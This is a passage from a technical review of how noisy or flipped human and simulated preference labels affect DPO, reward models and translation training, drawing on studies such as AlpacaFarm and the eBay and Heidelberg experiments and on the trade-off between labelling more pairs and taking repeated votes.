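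The last term appears because reversing a wrong label corrects it. If 25% of the labels were wrong at the start, flipping a random 40% of all labels makes 45% wrong, not 65%.

| Labels wrong at the start | Wrong after 20% flips | Wrong after 30% flips | Wrong after 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| 37% | 42% | 45% | 47% |

Which row applies to Anthropic's data depends on what counts as an error. The crowd workers' agreement with Anthropic's researchers suggests an error rate of 25% to 37%, depending on how reliable the researchers were. If only obvious slips count, the rate could be closer to 5%.

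With a starting rate of 25%, flipping 40% of the labels raises the noise rate only to 45%, an increase of 20 points. This makes the horizontal axis misleading, but it doesn't explain why the curve is flat. Gao and colleagues found that added noise did more harm as the rate rose, so going from 25% to 45% should do more harm than going from 0% to 20%. The curve for UltraFeedback is just as flat, even though a language model supplied its labels.

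### The judge and the opponent

The studies judged their models by different criteria. Gao and colleagues used the same gold model to label the comparisons and to score the trained model, so learning from correct labels would raise the score. Nishimori and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge only helpfulness, but Anthropic's data also contains comparisons about harmlessness, in which the better answer may be a refusal. Reversing some of those labels might not lower a helpfulness score at all.

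Random mistakes by the judge also flatten the curve. If the judge picks the wrong answer with probability $j$, every difference in win rate shrinks by a factor of $1-2j$. This can explain only a little of the flatness here. A judge that erred more than 15.5% of the time could not have produced a win rate of 84.5%, even for a model that always gave the better answer. At an error rate of 15.5%, the measured loss of 4.9 points would correspond to a true loss of about 7.

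The measured effect of corrupted labels also depends on the opponent, because a model that easily beats a weak opponent can get noticeably worse and still win most of the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a model trained with DPO on partly flipped labels competes with one trained the same way on clean labels. With no flips, the expected score would be 50%. The model scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

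We can compare the two sets of results by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the language models themselves, giving each a strength in place of a reward. On Anthropic's data, the fall from 84.5% to 81.5% at 30% flips then implies a score of about 45% against the model trained without added flips. On UltraFeedback, the implied score is 47%. Both are well above 34.5%, so the choice of opponent explains only part of the gap.

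Another difficulty is that a win rate against a reference answer doesn't show how much training helped unless the win rate before training is known. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a win rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. Nishimori and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and their main comparison doesn't include that model's win rate just before DPO. If it already beat the reference answers 75% of the time, DPO added 9.5 points without flips and 4.6 points with 40% flips. The flips would then have removed about half of the benefit while lowering the win rate by only 4.9 points.

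The dataset may also affect how fast performance falls as more labels are flipped. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the probability that a label is flipped depends on the comparison. The performance of DPO and a related method, SimPO, dropped quickly as flips became more common. The drop was sharper on HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data, than on UltraFeedback. The paper attributes the difference to the wider gap between preferred and rejected answers in HH_Golden, which also made accuracy higher when the labels were clean.

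### Reward models

Experiments on reward models avoid some of these problems, because researchers can check the rewards directly without training a policy.

Sun and colleagues compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its score serves as the reward. Gold models labelled 40,000 pairs with error rates between 5% and 38%, and more of the errors were on close pairs. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers from language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

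The Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifier when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, it got worse faster, and the classifier overtook it. Human data probably contains enough errors to favor the classifier, since the 73% agreement in OpenAI's early projects implies an error rate of about 16%. But picking the best of 500 answers uses only their ranking, so the result may not carry over to training a policy.

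Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested the whole range of label noise on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators say which answer is better and by how much, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of these labels with random points on the scale and evaluated the reward model on two public benchmarks. A random label is as likely to favor the right answer as the wrong one, so only about half of the replaced labels reverse the winner.

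| Labels replaced | Winners reversed, among labels that name one | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Reversing the first 36% of winners lowered the RewardBench score by 12 points, and making the labels purely random lowered it by another 19. Gao and colleagues found the same general pattern for a much smaller model. The individual scores are unsteady, though. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 61.9% to 72.4% when the share of replaced labels went from 50% to 75%, so small differences between scores mean little. The reward model also used a training loss designed for graded preferences, and a standard Bradley-Terry model might respond differently.

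Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one point up or down the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. A one-point move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Disagreement about whether an answer is slightly or significantly better may therefore do little harm, at least with this training loss. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the type of noise hardly matters, because Gao and colleagues compared types that reversed the same number of preferences.

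A reward model's accuracy can also fall steadily as flipped labels are added, even at low rates. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to say which of two handwritten digits was larger, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Its accuracy was 89.8% with no added flips, and fell to 80.8%, 73.9%, 66.2% and 58.3% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. The labels still contained useful information, since another loss reached 82.2% at 30% flips. The network probably memorised individual wrong labels, because it saw the same 10,000 pairs 100 times. The researchers trained their language models for only one pass through the data.

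### Larger models and other algorithms

Few of the 2026 experiments on policies test enough noise rates to draw a full curve. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) comes closest to testing several algorithms on larger models, although it compares only three kinds of labels. Galatolo and Beloucif trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on original labels, random labels and labels from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained the probe on 500 labelled comparisons and then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On Anthropic's data, the probe matched the human label 57% to 62% of the time.

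Besides DPO, the experiments covered three related methods. CPO adds a contrastive objective, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and IPO changes the loss to limit overfitting. The table shows how often the 14-billion-parameter model trained on probe labels won and lost, as judged by another language model, and the remaining cases were ties. Nectar is a public collection of ranked chatbot answers.

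| Method | Against original labels, Anthropic | Against random labels, Anthropic | Against random labels, Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32% won, 66% lost | 48% won, 43% lost | 56% won, 37% lost |
| CPO | 35% won, 48% lost | 42% won, 31% lost | 69% won, 27% lost |
| KTO | 38% won, 49% lost | 57% won, 29% lost | 98% won, 1% lost |
| IPO | 85% won, 14% lost | 88% won, 9% lost | 8% won, 85% lost |

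With DPO, CPO and KTO, better labels produced better models, consistent with the earlier curves. IPO was an exception. Galatolo and Beloucif describe it as the method most robust to noise, partly because probe labels often did as well as the original ones. But on Nectar, random labels beat probe labels by a wide margin, and the same happened on UltraFeedback for four of the five models. This suggests that the scores depend on something other than label quality, so they are weak evidence that IPO tolerates noise.

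The DPO results also help to explain how a curve can be flat, because corrupting the labels cannot remove any improvement that does not depend on them. On Anthropic's data, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on probe labels beat its own starting point by 71% to 19%, but it beat the model trained on random labels by only 48% to 43%. At all five sizes, the model trained on probe labels had a smaller lead over the random-label model than over its starting point. This suggests that DPO improved the models, according to the judge, even when the labels contained no information. The constant reward that Choshen and colleagues tried in translation had a similar effect.

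Gao and colleagues found instead that training at 50% noise made the model slightly worse. In their experiment, the model being trained had written both answers in each pair, whereas Galatolo and Beloucif used answers from existing data sets. Those answers may have exposed the model to new content or a better style regardless of which answer the label favoured, but neither experiment tested this.

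The probe also gives a rough check on the theory of how much label errors reduce the value of labels. In four of the five models, DPO on 50,000 probe labels did better than DPO on 1,000 human labels but worse than DPO on 2,500. If the human labels are taken as correct, the probe's error rate $e$ was 38% to 43%, and the factor $(1-2e)^2$ makes its 50,000 labels equivalent to between about 1,000 and 2,900 correct ones. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes independent random errors and a probe trained on 500 examples will repeat the same kinds of mistake.

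Noise may do more harm when training runs in several rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data with repeated rounds of DPO. At the highest noise setting, the win rate fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so early damage can carry over. Most experiments that vary the amount of noise train for only one round, so they would not detect this.

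The available tests of GRPO use problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences. *VIMPO* (2026) reports that reversing 25% of the rewards lowered GRPO's results on mathematics benchmarks, but a single noise rate does not show how results change as noise increases. Several earlier papers had concluded that noise barely affects this kind of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this because one supposedly noisy data set behind the claim also contained correct labels, so its true noise rate was lower than stated. Overstating the noise rate makes a method look more robust than it is.

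## Simulated and human feedback compared on the same task

Researchers have to train the same model on simulated and human judgements, then compare the results, to find out whether artificial errors affect training the way human errors do. Two machine translation studies did this in 2018, and a chatbot study did it in 2023.

### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to use eBay users' ratings to improve an English-Spanish translation model that had not been trained on product titles. Spanish-speaking users who opened the page of an English product saw a machine translation of its title, which they could rate from one to five stars. The researchers collected about 148,000 ratings for 69,412 titles and used the average where a title had several.

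The translation model learned offline, from a fixed log of past translations and their ratings. The first of two methods raised the probability of a logged translation if its rating was above the running average and lowered it otherwise. The second also trained a reward model on the log and used it to score new translations as the translation model produced them. As a check, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the first method after shuffling the ratings among the translations.

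The same methods were run with simulated rewards for 62,162 titles, with each translation's BLEU score as its reward. The table shows BLEU on titles the model had not seen.

| Training | Simulated rewards | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| First method | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| First method, shuffled rewards | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Second method, with a reward model | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Simulated rewards improved the model by two to three points, but real star ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. With the second method, the translations scored 1.5 points higher on the reward model's own scale but needed more edits to match a human translation (64 per 100 words, up from 58). The reward model had scored seriously flawed translations much too highly.

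Kreutzer and colleagues checked the star ratings directly and concluded that they were too unreliable to learn from. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their averages had no correlation with the users' averages (−0.05), although the experts also hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.12). Three other experts looked at 2,000 user ratings and accepted 42% of them, mostly the high ones. Users gave a single star to one translated title, for a packet of bean seeds, which the experts rated 4.7 on average.

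### Other explanations for the failure

The Heidelberg study, published later the same year, treats the simulation's success as proof that unreliable ratings caused the failure. But raters can be consistent and still rate the wrong thing. Kreutzer and colleagues mention that users may have responded to the photograph, the product or the whole purchase. Collecting more ratings per title would not correct this problem.

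Disagreement among the experts lowers any correlation with their ratings, though probably not to zero. If we treat their kappa of 0.12 as the correlation between two experts, the average of three experts would have a correlation of about 0.54 with true quality. If the user averages had a correlation of even 0.3 with true quality, their correlation with the experts' averages should be about 0.16. A sample of 1,000 titles is large enough to distinguish 0.16 from −0.05, so the stars seem to have contained almost no information about translation quality. The experts' tendency to accept high ratings and reject low ones is also consistent with this, if most of the translations were good.

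The simulation also differed from the real experiment in ways that have nothing to do with the raters:

- The simulated rewards were for translations by the model in training, but eBay's users had rated translations by a different system, the one that eBay was running at the time.
- The simulated reward was almost the same measure as the final test. A user might give five stars to a good translation that shares few words with the reference, and learning from that rating would not raise BLEU.
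- Half of the titles had an average of five stars, which left little room to distinguish good translations from excellent ones. The simulated scores were spread more evenly around a middle value.
- For the second method, the learning rate was a thousand times higher in the simulation than with the star ratings.

Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems because it varies only the choice of translations. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the model to imitate logged translations and also rewarded it for output that resembled them. The BLEU score was 34.4 with only the five-star translations, 34.2 with a random selection of the same size, and 34.5 with the whole log. Training on translated product titles raised the score by six points, but selecting them by star rating made no measurable difference. However, the two selections did not differ much in quality ratings, since 55%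 of the random one also had five stars.

Users' clicks were more useful than their star ratings. When somebody searches eBay in Spanish and clicks on a translated title, the search shows which words that person uses for the product. For example, one shopper searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado", but the title used "cerradura". Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the searchers' words, which raised the share of search words that appeared in its translations from 46% to 68%. A model that imitated the same titles without this reward reached 63%, and its BLEU score was only 0.1 points lower. Clicks are also human feedback, so the failure of the star ratings doesn't show that ordinary users' behaviour is useless for training.

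### Sixteen students and 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg wanted to know whether human ratings would work if they were more reliable. The 16 students rated 800 translations from TED talks, and another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of no preference. Both groups judged some items twice, so the researchers could measure each student's consistency as well as agreement between students. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

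| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each student's scores | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping the most contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| After dropping inconsistent students | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Average agreement with own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

In the study, ratings and comparisons of translations were equally reliable before any filtering. When the researchers dropped contested items instead of people, comparisons were slightly more reliable. Students were also somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings have the advantage that researchers can correct them for harshness, which raised alpha by 0.05. Later papers cite the study as evidence that ratings are more reliable. In a 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues support this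 with the figures 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, which describe only the 8 of 16 raters and 5 of 14 comparers who passed different thresholds for consistency.

The researchers then trained reward models on the human judgements and on simulated ones, and used each reward model to fine-tune the translation system. They tested each reward model by measuring how well its scores predicted the number of edits a translation needed. A higher correlation in the next table means a better prediction.

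| Training data for the reward model | Reward model's correlation | Final BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | – | 27.0 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Human ratings | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Human ratings, consistent students only | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Simulated comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Human comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Human comparisons, consistent students only | 0.13 | – |

Human ratings worked almost as well as error-free simulated ones, with noise lowering the result by about 0.1 points. The shortage of ratings lowered it by more than four points. The system reached 32.5 when it could get an exact simulated score for every new translation, instead of relying on a reward model trained on 800 scored translations.

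### Better agreement without better translations

Filtering out inconsistent students raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1. Kreutzer and colleagues still conclude that more reliable feedback leads to better reward models, which lead to better translations. The filtering result is a poor test of this claim, though it seems to contradict it.

Alpha describes the reliability of one student's scores, and the reward model learned from the average of all of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average. If $k$ people rate every item and the agreement between individuals is $\alpha$, then

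$$R_k=\frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

where $R_k$ is the correlation we would expect between their average and the average of another $k$ similar people.

| Group | People | Alpha | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 16 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Consistent raters | 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| All comparers | 14 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Consistent comparers | 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Dropping half of the raters improved the training data only slightly because averaging had already removed most of the noise. For comparisons, dropping nine of the 14 people did more harm than their inconsistency had. The reward model trained on ratings also got slightly better after filtering, and the one trained on comparisons got slightly worse (from 0.131 to 0.126). These changes are too small to prove anything, but they match the formula's predictions.

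A real test would be to train two systems on one rating per translation, one using ratings from consistent students and the other using ratings from inconsistent ones. Without averaging, the reward model would be exposed to the full difference between 0.28 and 0.51. The same is true when developers pay for only one judgement per item, as most early chatbot projects did.

The other evidence for the claim is that ratings led to a better system than comparisons did, but the feedback format must explain most of that difference. Simulated ratings beat simulated comparisons by about as much, and simulated judgements have no inconsistent raters. There were 800 scores to learn from but only 400 comparisons. The simulated comparisons were also weak signals, since a translation that beat its rival by 30 BLEU points, a very large margin, counted as only a 57% preference.

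The close match between human and simulated ratings may have another cause. One reward model was trained with student ratings and the other with simulated ratings, but most of each training batch came from the same 90,000 automatically scored translations, which would have made the two models more alike. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the automatic scores, which would show how much the 800 ratings contributed.

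The Heidelberg system improved with about a ninth as many ratings as eBay had collected. Its raters were fluent in both languages, had instructions and saw no product that could distract them. Each translation also had 16 ratings, compared with about two per title on eBay. Because the two studies also differed in the type of text and the training method, comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

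### A simulated crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that uses language models as annotators, so that researchers could develop methods for training chatbots without paying human annotators each time. Labelling 10,000 pairs of answers cost about $3,000 with crowd workers and would cost about $60 with the simulator.

The simulator has 13 artificial annotators, with five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Their instructions and examples differ, and two are instructed to favour long or short answers. The simulator also reverses 25% of the labels at random when it produces training data, but not when it evaluates finished models.

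Dubois and colleagues checked the simulator by running the whole process twice, once with simulated annotators and once with crowd workers. In each run, the annotators supplied the training labels and judged the finished models. Both runs started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The crowd workers were the 16 out of 34 applicants who had agreed most with the researchers on a test. The table shows win rates against Davinci003.

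| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration: imitating the answers that the reward model scores highest | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Choosing the best of 1,024 answers by reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |

The simulated and human versions ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models such as GPT-4, which Dubois and colleagues judged but did not train. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, based on six models. Two of those six had learned only from example answers, so only four methods test whether simulated preferences can replace human ones. The simulated version ranked all four in the same order as the human version, which would happen by chance about one time in 24.

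The simulation was less accurate about how much each method helped. PPO raised the win rate over the starting model's by about 10 points in the simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration raised it by 5.2 points in the simulation but 1.4 with people, and imitating the preferred answers made no difference in the simulation but lowered it by 6.4 points with people. Each win rate has a standard error of almost two points, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

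The best training settings also differed between simulated and human labels. PPO worked best with a penalty of 0.002 for moving away from the starting model when the labels were simulated, and 0.02 when they were human. Part of the reason may be that the simulated labels were noisier, since noisier labels shrink the reward gaps and so call for a weaker penalty. However, Dubois and colleagues note that the right penalty also depends on how long training lasts.

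### Flips and overoptimisation

Training on human labels led to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores kept rising past a certain point while people liked the answers less. The full simulator reproduced this. When a single GPT-4 annotator supplied the labels instead, win rates rose throughout the experiment. A researcher relying on that annotator's labels would have concluded that choosing the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO, but PPO did better with human feedback.

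The simulator adds variability in two ways, which Dubois and colleagues tested separately. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used it to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets of candidates.

| Annotators | 25% random flips | Win rate as the number of candidates grows |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 annotator | No | Keeps rising |
| 13 annotators | No | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 annotator | Yes | Rises, then appears to fall |
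| 13 annotators | Yes | Rises, then falls most clearly |

Random flips were therefore the main cause in the simulation. A reward model's score for an answer reflects partly the answer's real quality and partly an error. The highest-scoring of four answers is usually good, but the highest-scoring of 1,024 is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Noisier labels make the errors larger, so picking the highest score starts to select overrated answers when there are fewer to choose from.

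With enough data, random flips would not harm this kind of selection, but AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 comparisons. By the earlier formula for close pairs, a 25% flip rate makes these about as informative as 2,500 correctly labelled comparisons, and a reward model trained on so little data may rank many answers wrongly. Training on 2,500 unflipped labels might produce the same overoptimisation, but Dubois and colleagues did not test this.

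They also chose the 25% flip rate by testing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and taking the smallest that produced overoptimisation, rather than by measuring it in people. The simulator therefore resembles human data on this point partly because of how they built it. As an independent check, they measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, compared with 26% for the 13 simulated annotators without flips and 43% with them.

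Random label flips are also a crude model of human disagreement, which includes differences in taste that a reward model might partly learn if it had information about the annotators. The ablation shows that random errors are enough to produce overoptimisation, but not that they caused it in the human data.

The most direct evidence about the cost of noise comes from a final experiment in which people judged models trained on different labels.

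| Model | How often one label differs from the majority | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 44% |
| PPO on labels from 13 annotators with flips | 43% | 43% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 annotator | 10% | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 35% | 55% |

The noisiest labels gave no improvement, but the human labels produced the best model despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). Its disagreements with people were probably more systematic, because it made nearly the same choice each time, whereas some of the errors in the human labels could average out. However, the difference between 50% and 55% is only about two standard errors. The crowd workers who judged the models also came from the same group that had labelled the training data, and a different group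 might have liked the GPT-4 version more.

This overlap also hides any bias that the workers shared. They preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the average answer grew from 278 to 683 characters after PPO on their labels. The human judges counted this as an improvement. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the answers had become more accurate, and some still contained invented facts.

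### Corrections as preferences

Translation companies often pay people to correct machine translations before publication. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) treat each correction as a preference for the corrected translation over the original, so nobody has to choose between two similar translations. They argue that this preference is reliable by construction, since the translator made the changes to improve the text.

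Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model for translation, was fine-tuned on 7,000 corrected sentences in German and 9,290 in Russian. Teaching the German model to imitate the corrections also made the faulty originals more probable, because the two versions share most of their words. A preference-training step afterwards widened the gap between the two probabilities. An automatic quality score rose from 97.0 to 97.6 for German and from 93.6 to 94.8 for Russian.

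Berger and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results or to compare the same translations in the usual way, so they argued for reliability without measuring it. Many corrections also contain no preference, because translators left 57% of the Russian sentences and 6% of the German ones unchanged. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) trained a model on 800 pairs from similar data, and one of the two examples they print has the same German sentence as both winner and loser.

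Translators also correct the same text differently. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) studies business terms with several accepted translations. One company's dictionary lists 27 German equivalents for "transfer", and editors choose differently among them. After training on 123,518 corrected sentences, a model used an accepted term 94% of the time but the editor's exact term only 53.7% of the time. Preference training raised the exact-match rate to 56.3%. Another editor would probably have agreed with the model in some of the remaining mismatches. This disagreement is still in the data, but it can't be measured because each sentence has only one correction.

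A correction also shows only that the new version is better than the one the translator saw. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used corrected translations from Amazon's older systems to try to improve a newer model, whose own translations were already better than many of the corrected ones. Ordinary DPO did not improve the model. The share of translations that passed all seven quality checks fell by 0.4 percentage points for Hindi and 0.2 for Turkish, both within the margin of error.

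Their own method lowers the probability of both the old translation and its correction, but lowers the old one more. It also penalises the model for making its own earlier answers less likely, and limits how far each word's probabilities can move. With the same data, it raised the pass rate by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish, as judged by a language model. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, mostly in style and fluency, although accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Even perfectly reliable labels could mislead DPO in this experiment, because the winner in each pair was often worse than what the model would have written.

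### The assumptions of the 2017 simulation

The simulation by Nguyen and colleagues assumed that ratings scatter around a translation's true quality. As far as the experts could tell, the eBay star ratings did not scatter this way, and training on them failed completely. Training had not failed like this in any setting of the simulation, and it still brought some improvement at five times the normal human variance. The Heidelberg ratings fit the assumption much better.

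The simulation's main result, a loss of about 30% of the improvement at human levels of variance, is still untested. It applies to a single rating per translation. Averaging 16 independent ratings reduces the variance to about 6% of the original, and the simulation found no loss even at 20%. The tiny loss in the Heidelberg study is consistent with that result. Testing the 30% figure would require training a system on single ratings from careful people.

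The Heidelberg data contradicts two simplifications the simulation made about raters. The simulated raters in any one run were equally harsh, but the students differed from one another in how they used the scale. The simulation also made the size of the error depend only on a translation's score, whereas the students disagreed most when the source sentence was ungrammatical or the translation had left something out. The data doesn't show how much these differences would affect training, because Kreutzer and colleagues standardised all the scores and did not train a system without the contested items.

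The 2018 translation studies also did not test whether BLEU can stand in for human opinion, since both used automatic measures to judge the final systems. The question matters for newer work because many developers now use software to choose the preferred translation. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) did this for Slovene in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, using simple rules and COMET, a neural quality measure. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), annotators checked 200 preferences that automatic measures had produced. They agreed with 112, called 22 a tie and reversed 66, or 37% of the preferences excluding ties.

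Some of those contradictions will come from human inconsistency. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement on detailed evaluation tasks, and finds that on some of them language models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. But automatic measures can also be consistently wrong in one direction. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) found that all the measures it tested scored machine translations higher than human ones, and that the measures' correlation with readers' judgements ranged from weak to negative.

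The simulated raters in 2017 scored each new translation as the model produced it, so the model could try a different translation and find out immediately whether it was better. In the eBay and Heidelberg studies, people had rated a fixed set of translations before training began. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers likewise compared only answers from the starting model. The Heidelberg simulation suggests that live scores add several BLEU points when they are exact, but none of the three studies measured how much of that advantage would remain if people supplied the scores.

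## Training on comparisons that several people have labelled

A developer who can afford 30,000 judgements can collect one on each of 30,000 comparisons, or three on each of 10,000. Collecting several judgements per comparison reduces the effect of mistakes and shows where people disagree, but it leaves the model with fewer comparisons to learn from. The developer also has to decide what to do when the judgements differ.

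### One label on three pairs, or three on one

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e=0.25$. A majority of three is wrong if all three err or if exactly two do:

$$E=e^3+3e^2(1-e)=0.016+0.141\approx 0.156$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 25% to 15.6%, but it requires three labels per comparison. By the earlier formula for close pairs, a label with error rate $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ error-free labels. The table applies this formula to four ways of using three labels.

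| Use of three labels | Error rate of the labels used | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label on each of three pairs | 25% | 0.75 |
| Majority vote on one pair | 15.6% | 0.47 |
| One pair, kept only if the vote is unanimous | 3.6% | 0.38 |
| One pair, with unanimous votes weighted more heavily | 3.6% or 25% | 0.52 |

Labelling three new pairs once each is the most useful option, even though those labels contain the most errors. Dropping split votes is the worst option here, because it discards labels that are as good as any single annotator's. When the vote is two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two, so the majority is wrong 25% of the time, as often as a single annotator.

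If annotators err with probability $e$, a majority vote of three is worth $(1+2e-2e^2)^2$ single labels. That is 1.4 labels when they err 10% of the time and 1.9 when they err 25% of the time. It never exceeds 2.25, although each vote requires three labels.

The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing a comparison. If 25% of labels are wrong, taking the majority of three labels per pair is better value than using single labels when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as judging it once. AlpacaFarm's crowd labels cost about 30 cents each, and a language model can usually generate two more answers for less than that. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce, as they may be in a specialised field such as medicine.

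The formula also assumes that training averages out labelling errors. If a network memorises wrong labels instead, as the one that compared handwritten digits probably did, cleaner labels may improve the model more than the formula implies.

### Tests of more items against more labels

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested this choice by training three language models on a budget of 12,000 labels. The models ranged from a simple word-based one to a network with 750 million parameters. The tasks were classification and question answering, not preferences. The table shows average scores across the models (only the two larger ones for question answering).

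| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, majority of three | 10,000 items, with 1,000 suspect ones relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat majority votes for all 11 combinations of task and model. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

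The last column shows a way to make repeated labels worth their cost. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once and trained a model on them. They then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items where the model's prediction and the label conflicted most. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels they selected this way were wrong. They also tried relabelling 1,000 random items instead, but tested this on only one model. That model did worse on every task than when it was trained on 12,000 items labelled once.

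The same method could mislead a developer who uses it on preferences, because a reward model's prediction will also conflict with the label when an annotator has an unusual but sincere taste. Two more votes would then usually replace that annotator's view with the common one.

Evidence about evaluation supports the same conclusion. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to rank finished translation systems. Three professional translators had marked the errors in every translation of 181 documents, by 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies, then measured how often a second study agreed with the first on the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different.

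Rankings were more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings on half as many documents. Evidently, the systems' relative scores varied more from document to document than from rater to rater. Having one person rate every system's translation of a given document helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English-German, because a harsh rater then lowers every system's score on that document.

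These raters were experts, and Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit amateurs. They also cite earlier work with crowd workers, which found that a reliable score needed at least 15 ratings per translation. The two results concern different tasks. Errors on single translations cancel out in a ranking of systems, but not in a score for one particular translation. Repeated labels are therefore easier to justify for a test set than for training data.

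Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much each extra vote helps predict another person's label. They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. They hid one person's label and predicted it first with no votes on that turn, then with one of the others' votes, then with both. In two of the collections, the first vote raised the typical probability given to the hidden label by almost 80%, and the second raised it by another 20% to 25%. In the third, the gains were 20% and 7%.

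Wen and colleagues also found that spreading votes evenly across turns worked better than collecting three votes on some turns and none on the rest. This held at all five budgets in all three collections, and the difference was significant in 14 of the 15 cases. The test concerned forecasting, in which votes on one turn helped to predict the labels on the next, so turns without votes gave very poor forecasts. In training, developers leave out unlabelled items, so the result only indirectly supports collecting single labels.

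### What a split vote becomes

A developer who already has several votes per comparison faces a different choice. The table shows what the target reward gap would be if the training data contained only one pair, judged by four annotators.

| Vote | Majority label | Contested pairs dropped | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | As large as possible | As large as possible | As large as possible |
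| 3–1 | As large as possible | Pair unused | 1.1 |
| 2–2 | No winner | Pair unused | 0 |

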